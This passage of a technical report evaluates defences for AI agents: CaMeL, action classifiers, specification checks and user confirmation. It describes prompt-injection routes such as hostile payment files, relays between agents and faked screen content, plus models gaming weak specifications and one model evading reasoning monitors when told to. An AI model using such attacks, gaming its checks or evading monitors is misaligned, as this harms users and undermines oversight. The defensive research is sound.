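CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent instructs another. The first agent may copy text from an email into its instructions, and the second then treats that text as a trusted request. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on each model. The average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. All the attacks that still succeeded passed from one agent to another in this way. An extended version of CaMeL, which sends outside data separately from instructions, stopped them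 all. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so CaMeL only helped weaker models.

Some requests tell the agent to follow outside text. If a user asks an agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, an attacker who replaces the file can choose who gets the money. The CaMeL paper excludes this case from the system's scope. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can approve chosen pieces of outside data when it writes its program. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both involving a payment file like this. Without the ability to approve outside data, the agent blocked the attack but also couldn't pay genuine bills from a file.

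The labels also have gaps. CaMeL treats hostile text as trusted if the user pastes it into the request. Garby and colleagues found that a program can leak a secret through a step it skips, because CaMeL labels only the values that the program changes. CaMeL also doesn't try to prevent hostile text from producing a misleading summary, since a summary isn't an action.

Agents that work from screenshots are also vulnerable because an attacker can change what appears on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), fake cookie notices and subtly altered images got past a defence that compared separate readings of the page's code and its screenshot. A broader check would have blocked more legitimate pages.

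CaMeL also depends on people to write its policies and approve exceptions. As Willison notes, its designers acknowledge that repeated approval requests can wear users out. Such approvals may provide little protection, as with the testers who approved 86% of dangerous commands.

CaMeL would also miss query A from the deletion example. The query comes from the manager's own request and contains no outside data, so its labels pass every check. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL with rules about what the user wants the plan to do. A language model reads the request and fills in rule templates, such as one that allows an action only after another, or one that lets only listed actions change anything. Ordinary code turns the completed templates into logic, and a model checker, a program that examines every path through a plan, tests the plan before any tool runs. Such a rule could require a backup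 before a deletion, but it couldn't distinguish query A from query B, because both call the same tool at the same point in the plan.

### Attacks on action classifiers

Claude Code's action classifier doesn't read web pages or files, so hostile text can reach it only through the agent's actions. If a file tells the agent to upload secret keys, the classifier evaluates an upload the user never requested. Anthropic adds a separate scanner that checks incoming text and warns the agent about suspicious instructions. An attack therefore has to get past the scanner, get the agent to follow it, and produce an action that looks legitimate to the classifier.

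Anthropic, which makes one of the tested products, paid the company Trajectory Labs to run an independent test. The test used 72 injection scenarios, each run ten times per model. A successful attack would have caused serious harm in real use, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

| System | Permission checks off | Automatic review on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 attempts for each model |
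| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without the classifier, so the result is weak evidence of how much the classifier helps. An average of 0.09% is about two successes in 2,160 attempts. The Codex figures are better evidence of the effect of automatic review, which stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

Trajectory Labs tuned the attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, so no tested model faced attacks tuned to that model itself. An attacker who can practise on the target would probably do better. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test of another older model, Claude Opus 4.5, in which adaptive attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% of the time with a hundred. Repeating a scenario also adds less information than writing a new one. Even zero successes in 72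 independent scenarios would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4%.

The comparison between the companies is also dated. OpenAI updated Codex's reviewer soon after the test, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in either company's browser extension.

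Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier more directly by inserting harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. It showed Anthropic some of the attacks the classifier had missed, and Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the agent's environment. Apollo then retested it, partly with attacks Anthropic had never seen. On these unseen attacks, the updated classifier caught about half of the ones the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of the ones the earlier version had caught.

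Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the unseen attacks also started at 12%, the changes Anthropic reports would have brought their miss rate to about 8%.

The classifier seems better at stopping data theft than at judging whether a vague request permits an action. In Anthropic's test of the first version, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside, many of them disguised, compared with 17% of the real actions that exceeded the user's permission. Sending private data to a stranger conflicts with almost any request, so the classifier rarely has to interpret vague wording to catch it.

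### Changes in the wording of a request

If rewording a request changes its meaning, a check should change its verdict; otherwise, the verdict should stay the same.

Checks vary in how well they detect altered requests. VeriSafe Agent, at its best, missed one of 150 altered phone instructions. In the tests for *claimcheck*, a direct judge missed about a quarter of the Dafny pairs in which the researchers had altered the request, and it rejected 20% of the faithful contracts.

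To test harmless changes, the same researchers reworded the formal text and left the request unchanged. Depending on the language, claimcheck accepted 78% to 95% of the original texts and 77% to 90% of the reworded ones. The better-informed direct judge accepted 70% to 92% of the originals and 64% to 82% of the reworded ones. Neither method was very sensitive to rewording, but both rejected many correct texts.

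These results don't show how often paraphrasing a question leads a model to write a different database query or program. A developer could measure this without a reference answer by giving the model several paraphrases of the same question and using an equivalence checker to compare the resulting queries.

Someone would first have to decide which paraphrases mean the same thing. "Customers whose last order was before January" implies that the customer has ordered at least once, but "customers who have not ordered since January" does not. A model that writes different queries for the two may have understood both correctly.

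Vague requests also seem to make hostile content more dangerous. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the request leaves to outside text:

- In a fully specified task, the request contains every detail, such as a new postal address.
- In a task with open details, the request names the action, such as paying a bill, but the amount or recipient is in a file.
- In a task with an open action, the request tells the agent to do whatever a list or web page says.

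Without a defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the action open, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the other two groups. When the attacks adapted to PIGuard, they succeeded in 54.2% of cases with an open action and 17.3% of fully specified ones. When a user tells the model to follow a list, it is hard for a filter to tell a hostile entry from a genuine one.

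The groups contain different tasks, so the vague wording may not explain the whole difference. A stricter test would word the same task at several levels of detail. The permission experiments in the previous section did something similar without an attacker, and adding one sentence about scope greatly reduced false acceptances.

Asking the user to clarify a vague request may give attackers a new opening. Ma and colleagues cite *ASPI*, a 2026 study that found agents much easier to hijack while they were seeking clarification. A system that asks questions should therefore check that the answer comes from the user.

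### Models that learn to pass the check

Training a model to write verified programs usually means rewarding it when the verifier accepts a proof. A program that satisfies a weak specification then gets the same reward as one that does what the user wanted. For example, a program can satisfy one of the altered contracts in *claimcheck* by always returning zero.

The problem can grow during training if the model also writes the specifications. Suppose half of its specifications are weak, and it succeeds on 90% of the weak ones but only 40% of the strong ones. If the next round of training uses only the successes, 69% of the examples have weak specifications (0.45 / (0.45 + 0.20)). If the model then writes weak specifications at that rate, their share of the successes rises to 84% after the second round and 92% after the third. Selecting only the successes is enough to cause this increase,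 even if the model has no intent to cheat.

AlphaVerus, a 2024 system, collects verified programs in Verus and reuses them as examples in later prompts, without training its model. Weak specifications among those examples could still lead the model to write more of them, so AlphaVerus tests specifications with trivial programs that do no useful work and discards any specification that such a program satisfies. For the deletion request, this test would reject the rule "no remaining account has a last_order before 1 January 2026", because a program that deletes every account satisfies it.

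In the training example above, a screen like this would have to discard more than 56% of the successes with weak specifications to stop the share of weak specifications from growing. Fewer than 40% of all weak specifications would then pass both the verifier and the screen, which is below the success rate for strong ones. This assumes that the screen never discards a strong specification.

Trivial programs can't expose every faulty specification. The contract that requires removing the last element of a list instead of the first passes the screen, because returning an empty list or the unchanged list doesn't satisfy it. A postcondition that keeps customers without orders when the manager wants them removed also passes. If training continues with such a screen in place, it will catch a smaller share of the weak specifications, because those that remain will increasingly be ones that trivial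 programs can't satisfy.

Evidence from actual training is limited. In Zhu and Choi's experiment, the share of rewarded queries that a solver could distinguish from their references didn't fall during training. The vericoding audit found weak specifications among successful proofs, but it didn't measure whether training makes such specifications more common.

A capable model may also get past a monitor that reads its reasoning. When testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Claude Code's classifier doesn't use the agent's reasoning, so misleading reasoning can't influence it directly, but a model could still learn to choose harmful actions that look routine.

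The table rates each method against the three sources of pressure. "Untested" means that none of the studies described here measured that combination.

| Method | Hostile content | Changed or vague wording | Model trained to pass the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | Untested. A harmful action in a valid format would pass. | Untested. The format rules don't depend on the request. | Untested |
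| Equivalence checking | Untested | Untested | Mixed. A solver exposed queries that a simpler check had rewarded, but no study trained a model against the solver. |
| Specification extraction | Strong if the specification comes only from the request, but CaMeL completed far fewer tasks in several tests. | Strong for altered phone instructions. Untested for harmless rewording. | Weak. Wrong programs can satisfy weak specifications, and screening with trivial programs catches only some of these. |
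| Back-translation | Untested | Mixed. It caught most mismatches but rejected 10% to 23% of harmlessly reworded formal texts. Untested for harmless rewording of requests. | Untested |
| User confirmation | Weak. Testers blocked 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. No study used real injections. | Untested | Untested |
| Automatic action review | Mixed to strong. Codex's reviewer stopped about 70% of otherwise successful injections, and Claude Code's classifier missed 7% of Apollo's planted attacks. | Weak when the request leaves out the scope, much better when it states the scope. | Untested for trained evasion. One model sometimes evaded reasoning monitors when told to. |
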